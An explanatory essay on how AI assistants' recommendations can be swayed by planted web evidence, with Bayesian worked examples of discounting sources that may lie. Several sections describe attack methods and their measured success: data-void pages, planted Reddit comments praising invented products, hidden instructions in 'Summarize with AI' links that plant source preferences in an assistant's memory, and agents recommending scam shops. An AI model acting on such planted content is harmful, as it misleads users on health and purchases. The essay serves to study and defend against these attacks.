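# Keeping AI recommendations cautious when the evidence behind them may be adversarial

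## What does it mean to give advice on evidence that may be manipulated?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give advice on matters such as medicines, investments and purchases. Each is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. That writing stops at some date and covers obscure subjects thinly, so most assistants can also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. The advice then depends on what strangers have published, and some of them stand to gain from a particular answer.

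Adversarial evidence is information that someone has chosen, altered or planted to change the advice, whereas noisy evidence is sometimes wrong by accident. An assistant often cannot tell from a page alone which kind it has, and it still has to answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, imagine a parent who asks whether a supplement called "Ulvexa" is safe for a child. A fraudster chose the name because no web page mentioned it, then published a few pages about it and praised the product in a parents' forum. The assistant searches for the name, finds only the fraudster's pages and gives the parent a confident answer with citations.

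### From a question to a recommendation

Retrieval is the step in which an assistant fetches documents or web pages and gives them to the model before it answers. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The system rewrites the user's question as search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, and a ranking component scores them for relevance and credibility. The language model then uses the remaining passages to write an answer, which is a recommendation if the user asked what to do.

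The companies' own descriptions fit this outline. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a question about cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for CCR8 drug development, then use the results to write a narrower query about a single compound. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly on stable matters such as established facts. In the basic version, every result goes into the context window, the text available to the model as it writes. Newer versions let the model run code that filters the results first. This code filters for relevance, and a planted page about the product in question is highly relevant.

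This division of labour creates a safety problem because the model searches mostly on topics where its own knowledge is limited, so it has little to check a page against.

The user is poorly placed to help detect manipulation. Guerra and colleagues point out that on an ordinary results page, a reader can see when the top hits are an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums with no reputable source among them. A fluent AI answer hides this. The answer may even include a page's content without linking to it, leaving the user nothing to inspect. OpenAI warns that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells users to consult an authoritative source when accuracy matters.

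### Where someone can interfere

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts attacks on such systems by where the attacker first intervenes. Four methods matter most for changing a recommendation: supplying false content, presenting content selectively, manipulating search rankings, and planting hidden instructions.

False content is the simplest kind of manipulation. The Ulvexa pages exploit what researchers call a data void, a search term with little or no reliable material to contradict a lie. In tests by Guerra and colleagues, a single planted page was sometimes enough. The publisher does not need a website either. Liu and colleagues examined 22 public platforms tied to sources that AI search engines cite often or across many questions, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Users can therefore infer little about who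 wrote a page from how often an assistant cites the site.

Selective evidence can mislead even when every statement in it is true. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a pamphlet that the American tobacco industry's research committee sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954. The pamphlet emphasised research favourable to smoking and cast doubt on the rest. Similarly, a supplement seller can publicise three trials that found no side effects and omit a fourth that found some.

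Rank matters because a page that never appears in the search results cannot influence the answer. Google now counts attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses in its search engine as spam, alongside older tricks such as buying links, mass-producing pages and taking over expired domains. One of its examples of an expired domain being misused is a medical charity's former site that now sells commercial medical products. Writing style also affects whether a page is used. Guerra and colleagues examined 15 page features that earlier work had linked to visibility in AI answers and found that five raised the chance of retrieval and citation: accurate technical terms, an early summary, inline citations, statistics and safety guidance. A fraudulent medical page can include all five, just as a careful one does.

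Hidden instructions are addressed to the model, and the human reader may never see them. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a lasting preference in an assistant's memory. Many were behind a "Summarize with AI" button. A user who clicked it got a summary, but the assistant was also told to remember the company as a trusted source. The senders were all real businesses, including health sites. Such an instruction is meant to tilt answers in later conversations by raising the assistant's trust in one source, without making any claim about a product.

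*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) argues that defences that look for commands in a page do not protect against a page that only contains lies. To guard against false or selective content, the assistant has to assess what it reads as evidence and judge how far to believe it.

### Noise and adversaries

Security engineers use two images to distinguish accident from malice. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, with Anderson's "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time. Methods that handle random failures can be ineffective against such an opponent.

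Averaging across sources reduces error when the sources make independent mistakes. Suppose that honest reviews of a supplement reach the right verdict nine times out of ten, and that their mistakes are independent. An assistant that reads one review has a 10% chance of being misled. If it reads three and follows the majority, the chance falls to 2.8%, and with five it falls to 0.9%. Now suppose that the seller wrote all five. They all contain the error the seller wants, so reading more of them doesn't correct it. The seller can also adapt to how assistants judge evidence, by publishing more pages if they count pages or adding citations if they look for citations.

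An adversary can mislead people even with honestly reported results, by selecting those that chance has skewed. In the simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works somewhat more often, and they share all their results honestly. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence. A propagandist passes on to them only the results in which the new treatment did badly. In many versions of the simulation, the scientists correctly conclude that the new treatment is better, while the policy makers become almost certain that it isn't.

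If the new treatment works 60% of the time and each study has ten patients, about one study in six will record four or fewer successes by chance, so the propagandist has plenty of misleading results to choose from. The policy makers do the arithmetic correctly, but they treat a hand-picked sample as if it were random. Policy makers who heard from more scientists directly were harder to fool, which fits this explanation, because noisy results are a reliable guide only as part of a large and unbiased sample.

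### What is believed and what is at stake

A user who takes prescription medication asks an assistant whether a certain supplement is safe. The *state* is the fact, unknown to the assistant, that determines how its advice will turn out. The two possible states here are that the supplement is safe for this user or that it is harmful. The *actions* are to recommend the supplement, advise against it, or refer the user to a pharmacist. A *loss* is a number for how bad an action turns out in a given state.

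We assume a loss of 10 for recommending a harmful supplement and a loss of 1 for advising against a safe one, since the user goes without something useful. Recommending a safe supplement or advising against a harmful one carries no loss. Referral carries a loss of 0.4 whether the supplement is safe or harmful, for the time and trouble. Only the proportions between these figures matter.

The *prior* is the probability of each state before the assistant has read anything. The *expected loss* of an action is its average loss, with each state weighted by its probability. If the prior probability of harm is 0.2, recommending has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, advising against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and referring 0.4. The expected-utility rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss under one probability distribution, so on the prior alone the assistant should refer.

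Next the assistant searches and finds a review with the verdict "safe". How much this should move it depends on the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing that verdict in each state. An honest review reaches the verdict "safe" in 90% of cases where the supplement is safe and in 10% of cases where it is harmful. The *posterior* is the probability of a state after the evidence, and Bayes' rule computes it from the prior and the likelihood:

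P(harmful | "safe") = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027

The review has cut the probability of harm from 20% to 2.7%, and the ranking of the actions changes with it.

| Action | Loss if safe | Loss if harmful | Expected loss before the review | Expected loss after it, at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| Advise against | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
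| Refer to a pharmacist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Recommending is now the best action. If the verdict had been "harmful", the same formula would have given a 69% probability of harm, and advising against would have been best, with an expected loss of 0.31.

The calculation separates what the assistant believes (the prior, likelihood and posterior) from what is at stake (the losses). *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) covers the simpler choice between acting and holding back, where the two possible errors have different losses. The best choice there changes at a threshold that depends only on those losses. If the assistant could only recommend or advise against, with a loss of 10 for recommending something harmful and 1 for advising against something safe, the threshold would be a probability of harm of 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. Adding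 the option of referral replaces this threshold with two. Recommending is best below 4%, referral between 4% and 60%, and advising against above 60%. At 2.7%, recommending is best, but the probability is not far below the 4% threshold.

Raising the stakes should change these thresholds but not the estimated probability. Some models change the probability anyway. Yamin and colleagues had six small language models estimate the probability of an event, then gave them the same evidence with a decision to make and varied only the costs. Before any special training, the models changed their estimates once costs appeared, and also chose actions that did not follow from the estimates they had just given. An assistant that inflates the probability of harm because the harm would be terrible counts its severity twice, in the probability and in the loss. In the supplement case, inflating the probability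 from 2.7% to 5% would turn a recommendation into a referral with no change in the evidence.

All of this takes the review at face value. The honesty probability, *h*, is the probability that a source truthfully reports what it knows. With probability 1 − *h*, the seller or an ally has planted the review, and its verdict is always "safe". The posterior of 2.7% is correct only if *h* = 1. Taking more reviews at face value makes the problem worse. Treating five "safe" reviews as honest and independent would lower the estimated probability of harm to about four in a million, even though one person could have written all five in an afternoon.

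At the other extreme, *h* = 0, the verdict would be "safe" whatever the truth, so the review carries no information, the probability of harm stays at 20%, and referral remains the best action. An assistant that has found one unfamiliar page about an obscure supplement is rarely at either extreme. It needs a way to choose between recommending, advising against and referring when *h* is below 1, or when it has no good grounds for assigning *h* a value.

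## How easily does planted evidence change what assistants recommend?

A planted page changes advice only if the search returns it and the model relies on it. Researchers have measured both steps, mostly in simulations, because false pages on the real web could mislead people. In many of these tests, the models treated a false page as if its honesty probability *h* were close to 1, and repeated its claim even when honest pages contradicted it. How often this happens varies widely with the model, the topic and the other pages the search returns.

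### One false article at the top of the results

This question is hard to study on the real web, because a model may already know an answer from its training and nobody knows how much of what it finds is false. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, avoided both problems by having GPT-5 write four fictional worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites, about laws, companies and court cases that do not exist. They wrote questions with known answers and discarded any that GPT-5 got right without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

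Each model could search, see the top ten results and read full articles, for up to 100 rounds. It answered every question ten times with clean search results and ten times with a false article, written for that question, at the top of the first search's results. All the honest articles remained available. One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law on AI agents. At least four independent articles gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that did not exist and called the lower figure a common mistake.

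| Model | Correct with clean results | Correct with one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All six models come from OpenAI. The two smallest could barely do the task, so their scores don't measure the effect of planted evidence. The newest, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so these figures don't represent the best models at the end of 2026.

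The false article hardly affected how much the models searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 search and reading calls per question with clean results and 6.61 with the false article. In one run that Shah and Ozgur describe as representative, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered "$8,700,000" with a stated confidence of 90%. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including honest ones, and still gave the false figure.

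The models' stated confidence stayed high while their accuracy collapsed. This matters for any assistant that is supposed to refer users elsewhere when it is unsure. In the supplement case, referral is the best action when the probability of harm is between 4% and 60%. If a planted page makes an assistant confident, the assistant will estimate a probability outside that range and won't refer the user.

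Shah and Ozgur had already instructed every model to be sceptical, expect fabrications and compare sources. This general warning was not enough. They did not run the test without it, so it is unclear whether it helped a little.

People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one of the worlds, they answered 98% correctly when the search results were clean and 93% when the results included the false article. Shah and Ozgur use this only to show that the questions are solvable. The sample was small, and participants may have remembered some answers because the same questions came up in both conditions.

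Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models treat a high position in the results as a sign of reliability. But they never moved the false article further down, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its position from the effect of its text, which discredited the correct answer in advance.

### One document or several

A study of medical questions gives some reason to doubt that position is the whole explanation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models documents directly, without a search step. They took 49 questions from two public test collections on health misinformation. Of these, 22 concerned COVID-19 treatments and 27 concerned other treatments, such as zinc supplements to improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled real web pages as helpful if the pages agreed with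 the medical consensus and harmful if they did not.

The researchers also used pages that a language model had written to mislead. The most effective were the "Liar" documents, which the model wrote from scratch, given only the question and the wrong answer. The table shows the share of GPT-5's answers that matched the medical consensus when the question was neutrally worded.

| What GPT-5 read | General health questions | COVID-19 questions |
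|---|---|---|
| No document | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| One helpful page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| One harmful page by a human author | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| One "Liar" page | 2.6% | 31.1% |

The other five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, followed the same pattern. On neutrally worded general health questions, none of the six scored above 5% after reading a Liar page, even though they answered most of these questions correctly on their own. They resisted better on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models specifically against misinformation about the pandemic, but they did not test this. Any such training probably would not cover an obscure supplement.

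Scores near zero do not prove that the models were fully convinced. Suppose an assistant is 89% sure of the right answer and then reads one page that contradicts it. If it assumes the page is an honest review like those in the supplement case, correct nine times out of ten, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to about 47%. If it has to choose a side, it will choose the wrong one, even though it is almost undecided. Amirshahi and colleagues scored only which side each answer took, so a model that slightly favored the wrong answer would get the same score as one that was certain of it. The difference matters for advice, because an undecided assistant can refer the user to a pharmacist.

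Adding one helpful page partly restored accuracy in a test where GPT-4.1 received general health questions worded to favour the right answer. The model answered 1.7% of questions correctly when given only a Liar page, 39.1% when a helpful page came before the Liar page, and 45.0% when the helpful page came after it. Order therefore made little difference when the model had both pages. A top ranking may matter more for an agent that runs its own searches, because the agent has to decide whether to read past the first result.

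The proportion of helpful passages mattered much more than their order. When GPT-4.1 received eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, it often answered every question correctly. With eight Liar passages and two helpful ones, it answered about 4% of general health questions correctly, even when the wording of the question favored the correct answer.

Amirshahi and colleagues also let a ranking program choose the ten passages. On general health questions, about 94% of its choices were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral questions correctly. This is an extreme case because the collection held six machine-written misleading pages for every helpful one, so more than three quarters of the documents were adversarial before ranking. A seller of an obscure product might be able to flood the results like that, but hardly anyone could do it for a common medicine.

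A user's wording can make a harmful page more misleading. When given a harmful page written by a human, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 50.9% of general health questions whose wording favoured the correct answer and 32.6% of those whose wording favoured a wrong one, some of which began "My doctor told me that...". If a seller's advertising has already persuaded the user, the user may therefore word the question in a way that makes the assistant more likely to agree with the seller.

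### From a planted sentence to a finished report

Deep-research agents are assistants that run many searches and compile a long report with citations. All that searching may not dilute a single bad source. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that related questions kept leading the agents to the same few pages that the public can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

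Three researchers from Cornell Tech tested three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, on 176 questions about topics such as roadside assistance, dating apps and cancelling a subscription. The agents searched the real web, but a program intercepted the results. Whenever a chosen page appeared, the program added about 13 words praising an invented product or company to the page's search excerpt, without changing the page itself.

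Zhang and colleagues measured three outcomes separately. Exposure is the share of runs in which the search returned the altered page. Citation is the share of reports that cited that page. Mention, the attacker's goal, is the share of reports that named the invented product.

| Test | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention when exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
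| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Co-STORM, supplement questions | 21.5% | 21.1% | 10.0% | 46.5% |

The 38–51% range highlighted in the abstract, shown in the last column for the first three rows, covers only runs in which the search had already returned the altered page. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of the reports named the invented product. Some of these mentions were strong endorsements, such as Co-STORM's description of an invented dating app as the "top choice" for divorced men over 50.

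The planted text was a smaller share of what the agents read when they retrieved whole Reddit threads instead of short excerpts. Zhang and colleagues put about 130 words at the end of threads on three pages, and these words made up at most 4% of what the agents retrieved. Between 18% and 31% of all reports still named the invented product.

The effect also varied by topic. When exposed to planted evidence, Co-STORM and STORM named an invented roadside-assistance company in at least two thirds of their reports. STORM never named an invented cryptocurrency, and the other two agents did so in at most 30% of exposed runs. Zhang and colleagues guess that the model treats an unknown cryptocurrency as less plausible than an unknown roadside-assistance company.

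After a draft of the paper circulated, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit reported that people were already planting such comments. The researchers then ran the supplement test, giving Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from forum posts, all about compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them. The planted text described someone who had switched from the compound in question to one that does not exist. The fake compound appeared in 46 reports.

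In the main experiment, by contrast, questions about the best supplements for building muscle or losing weight almost never led to an altered page. Health authorities and similar sites probably cover those topics well enough to fill the search results. Obscure compounds are more like the data voids that Guerra and colleagues described.

A 10% rate is high when the possible harm is serious. Under the losses assumed in the supplement case, a 10% chance of recommending a harmful product leads to an average loss of 1.0, compared with 0.4 for referring every user to a pharmacist. This comparison covers only harmful products promoted with planted evidence. An assistant that does not know which products those are would also have to count the loss from referring users who ask about other products.

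These results have two important limits. First, the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers could not test commercial agents without publishing false text on the real web, so they only counted those agents' citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-generated pages and OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4%, which suggests that the two may differ greatly in exposure. Second, no honest page contradicts a claim about a newly invented product. The experiment therefore shows how easily an unknown product can enter a report, whereas Shah and Ozgur tested whether a lie can displace a well-supported truth.

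### Why simple filters did little

The most direct defence is to ignore every page that the public can edit. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, which stops the attack completely because the planted text is on them. It also leaves the agent with fewer sources. Co-STORM's average fell from 12.5 per question to 10.2, and it did not search for replacements.

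Blocking sites reduced the measured quality of the reports only slightly. A grading model's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, because these scores don't adequately reflect the loss of first-hand accounts from people who have used a product or dealt with a company. Their argument is reasonable, but their figures support it only weakly. Blocking looks worthwhile for a question about drug safety, where anecdotes are poor evidence anyway, though an attacker could respond by moving to a site that is not on the list.

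Filters that look for suspicious text performed badly. A common method discards passages to which a language model assigns low probability, on the assumption that manipulated text reads strangely. The planted sentences read more smoothly than genuine forum posts, so this filter would discard the genuine posts first. Inspecting the finished report worked no better, because only a sentence or two had changed. A manipulated report resembled its own clean version more closely than two clean reports on the same topic resembled each other.

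A language model could also check each excerpt before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking everything would add 33–61%. They don't say how many planted excerpts this would catch. Defences that combine several sources or check individual facts work differently and need separate tests.

### People and agents go wrong in different ways

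*The Illusion of Choice*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares people who take advice from a manipulated assistant, and might notice manipulation it missed, with AI agents that make the decision for them. The manipulation combined planted sources with hidden instructions to present the evidence with a slant. Adding those instructions requires control over the assistant, so the results overstate what someone could do with web pages alone.

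Manipulation reduced decision accuracy by up to 50 percentage points for people and 28 for agents. This seems to conflict with Shah and Ozgur's test, in which people scored 93% against the false article. The results probably differ because those participants read the articles themselves, whereas the people here relied on an assistant's account of the evidence, and a slanted summary removes many of the clues that a careful reader would use.

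Agents also corrected a first decision more often when new evidence arrived, in 93% of cases compared with 40% for people. They were worse at judging whether manipulation had taken place, reporting it in 48% of cases where there was none, compared with 30% for people. Only 60% of people who had received manipulated advice recognised this, even after disclosure.

These rates make suspicion an unreliable sign of manipulation. If one assistant in ten is manipulated, and people detect 60% of the manipulated ones and wrongly accuse 30% of the honest ones, then by Bayes' rule only 18% of accusations are correct, and users who ignored every assistant they suspected would mostly be rejecting honest advice.

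### What turns up on the live web

None of these simulations can supply a realistic value for *h*, because the researchers decided in advance to include a false page. Tests of real assistants come closer because they count how often bad pages appear in answers to ordinary questions, though they seldom show whether anyone planted those pages to influence an AI.

The largest recent test comes from Podqi, a company that sells anti-counterfeiting services to brands and so benefits from alarming results. In September 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy the products of 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds and found a risky site in about 9% of them. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini. The fullest account of the test is a Russian-language news report, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity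 отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026).

Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 57% of the answers containing a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment, and 9% warned against it. That works out to about 5% of all answers recommending a risky shop.

Podqi defined risk broadly, counting shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses that a fraudster could later take over. Some errors involved no adversary, as when the chatbots occasionally made up regional shops for brands that had none. Podqi also chose the questions itself, so its rates do not show how often real customers encounter risky sites, and the test did not measure how many people lost money. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between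 the two rounds, but Antipov's account does not establish whether the companies had fixed something or the search results had changed.

The risk depended strongly on the question. Antipov reports risky sites in 16% of answers about international delivery and regional shops, and about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. Netcraft, a security company that also has services to sell, asked four assistants for the login pages of large banks and retailers. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 responses. An assistant that used the same *h* for every question would trust pages about small brands too much and pages about large ones too little.

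It is also hard to tell attack from accident in individual cases. In June 2026 the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned websites of the British retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm in ChatGPT's answers. The fake shops advertised discounts of up to 80% and stole payment details. The journalist Shah (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* that Ask Silver suspected, but had not confirmed, that someone had deliberately poisoned the material ChatGPT draws on. According to TechSpot, a ChatGPT spokesperson said the sites were no longer in its search index. Removing them protects users from those sites, but the fraudsters could register new addresses.

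Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts an investigation by *The Guardian* into a website that posed as an American think tank. The site published about a hundred reports in nine days, totalling more than half a million words, to try to make chatbots argue in Israel's favour. The researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout traced it to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid through subcontractors. The column doesn't report how far the chatbots' answers changed. Landymore recalls that a BBC journalist did change ChatGPT's answers on a harmless subject, getting it to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater, which he had made up.

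Results from late 2026 suggest that how easily planted evidence changes a recommendation depends heavily on the model. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 shopping runs by nine AI models. The models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time. A fake that is obvious to a human reader is an easy test, so a perfect score does not show that a model would resist a carefully written medical page.

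Marketing companies have run similar tests with invented brands, and they too have a commercial interest in showing that AI answers can be influenced. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports an experiment by the agency Fractl in which models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of runs, though that maximum is little guide to the typical rate. In the first phase of *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs asked several assistants 56 questions about a made-up brand. Perplexity failed about 40% of them, while two versions of ChatGPT got 53 or 54 right.

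Gemini often refused to treat the brand as real because it found no mention of the brand in its search results or training data. This protects users from invented products, but it would also turn them away from a genuine company that opened last month, since a new business and a fraud can look equally unfamiliar to an assistant.

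## What does expected-utility reasoning advise when a source may be lying?

Expected-utility reasoning treats a page's honesty as another uncertain fact. The assistant includes *h* in Bayes' rule and then compares expected losses as before. In the supplement case, it should refer the user to a pharmacist unless it is at least 94% sure the review is honest.

### Why use a single probability distribution?

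The best-known argument comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage began with choices between acts whose consequences depend on an unknown state of the world, without assuming that people have probabilities in their heads. He listed conditions that consistent choices should meet. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. He proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they were maximizing expected value, using one probability distribution over the states and one scale of value for the consequences.

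One of these conditions, the sure-thing principle, is especially useful when a source may be lying. It says that if you would prefer one act to another whether you learned that something was true or false, you should prefer that act without knowing which. In the supplement case, referral beats advising against the supplement whether the "safe" review is honest (0.4 to 0.97) or planted by the seller (0.4 to 0.8). The assistant can therefore rule out advising against the supplement without knowing anything about *h*.

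Someone who breaks the principle can lose money. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, describe a bookmaker whose customer would prefer A to B once they knew which process produced a piece of evidence, whichever process it was, but prefers B while the process is unknown. The bookmaker charges a small fee to swap the customer's A for B, then reveals the process. The customer now wants A back, and the bookmaker returns it and keeps the fee.

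These arguments show that choices should be consistent with one another, but not that the probabilities behind them are accurate. An assistant that gave every page an *h* of 0.999 could satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still recommend many harmful products. The conditions also require the assistant to be able to compare any two acts. Some theorists reject this requirement and use a set of probability distributions instead.

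### Adding the liar to the calculation

The likelihood of a "safe" verdict is now a weighted average of the honest case and the planted one, in which the verdict is always "safe":

P("safe" | harmful) = *h* × 0.1 + (1 − *h*) × 1

P("safe" | safe) = *h* × 0.9 + (1 − *h*) × 1

If *h* is 0.9, these come to 0.19 and 0.91. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of harm of (0.2 × 0.19) / (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8 × 0.91), or 5.0%. The table shows the expected losses for several values of *h*.

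| *h* | Probability of harm | Recommend | Advise against | Refer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.4 | Recommend |
| 0.95 | 3.9% | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.4 | Recommend |
| 0.9 | 5.0% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.4 | Refer |
| 0.7 | 9.0% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.4 | Refer |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.4 | Refer |
| 0 | 20.0% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.4 | Refer |

Recommending beats referral only when *h* is above 0.94. If the assistant could only recommend or advise against, it would recommend whenever *h* was above 0.70. The 0.94 threshold is so high mainly because referral carries a small penalty. If that penalty were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the threshold would fall to 0.75. Ordinary expected-utility reasoning can therefore produce a lot of caution without any special rule for adversaries.

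Only honest reviewers give a "harmful" verdict in this model, so that verdict raises the probability of harm to 69% for any *h* above zero. Bad news about a product deserves more trust than good news if the seller is the only person with a motive to lie. That would change if a competitor were spreading fake complaints.

The calculation also shows how much checking is worth. When *h* is 0.9, referring the user carries a loss of 0.4. If the assistant could find out for certain whether the review was honest, it could recommend the supplement when it was and refer the user when it wasn't, which would reduce the average loss to 0.29. The check is worth making if it adds a loss of less than 0.11, a little over a quarter of the loss from a referral.

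### Why a surprising message lowers trust

Noor and Yang derive the weighted average from a small change to standard Bayesian updating, so it is less ad hoc than it may look. They list the conditions that identify someone who updates by Bayes' rule and fully trusts the stated reliability of the evidence. One is *homogeneity*, which means only the ratio between likelihoods matters. A verdict with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 should have the same effect as one with 0.009 and 0.001.

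Noor and Yang drop homogeneity and keep the other conditions. They prove that the person must then update as if the message came from the stated process with some fixed probability and otherwise from an alternative process. In the supplement case, that probability (their trust parameter) is *h*, and the alternative process is a seller who always says "safe".

Homogeneity fails because a message that an honest source would rarely send is a reason to suspect a dishonest one. Noor and Yang give the example of a text message, apparently from a sibling, asking for money. The request is probably real if the sibling texts all the time, but a scam becomes a much better explanation if the sibling nearly always phones, even if the sibling's texts are equally informative in both cases about whether they need money.

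The same reasoning applies to obscure supplements. Suppose that honest reviewers have covered only one obscure supplement in a hundred, while sellers have planted a "safe" review for one in ten, so the assistant starts out 90% sure that nobody has planted a review of the one it is searching for. If it then finds a "safe" review, the probability that the review is honest is only about 6%, because honest reviews are so rare in this data void that finding a favorable one is itself evidence that it was planted. The probability of harm is 18.9%, almost the same as before the search.

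People seem to make some allowance of this kind. In one experiment that Noor and Yang cite, 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the stated reliability of their information.

### When agreement is a warning

More reviews should help if each source is independently honest or dishonest. If each of five reviews has a separate 10% chance of being planted and all five say "safe", the probability of harm falls to about 0.01%. But one seller can write all five, so suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that a single seller planted every review and a 90% chance that they are all honest and independent.

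| Unanimous "safe" reviews | Probability of harm | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | Refer |
| 2 | 3.2% | Recommend |
| 5 | 3.8% | Recommend |
| 6 | 4.1% | Refer |
| 10 | 5.7% | Refer |
| 20 | 10.7% | Refer |

The second "safe" review lowers the probability that the supplement is harmful, but each one from the third onwards raises it. Honest reviewers make mistakes one time in ten, so even if the supplement were safe, twenty of them would all say so only 12% of the time, whereas planted reviews always agree. As the number of "safe" reviews grows, planting becomes the more likely explanation and the probability of harm rises back towards 20%.

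In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. They took error rates from an eyewitness experiment and assumed a 1% chance that the line-up was so biased that witnesses would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Confidence in the suspect's guilt began to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reached 95%. With a bias rate of one in ten thousand, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

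They conclude that a decision-maker using a probability threshold may also need an upper limit on agreement, beyond which the evidence counts as suspect. The right limit depends on how often the whole process fails, a rate they assumed rather than measured. The reversal also depends on the failure making the evidence uninformative. If biased witnesses were still slightly more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, enough of them agreeing would restore confidence.

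Language models differ greatly in how they handle sources that share an origin. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. It then tested models on false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints. A note explaining that the reprints were a single wire story reduced this only to 82%. The same note reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to zero.

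Newer models can do the arithmetic almost perfectly when given the numbers. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable and how closely related the reports were. When the prompt grouped the reports by source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in at least 2,970 of 2,976 cases. The smaller models did much worse.

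Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, telling the model to count each source only once. This made the two strong models less accurate when reports from the same source erred independently, because the models threw away good evidence. Their answers were typically off by about 21 percentage points. The rule is safe for exact copies, but it wastes information when the reports are only partly related.

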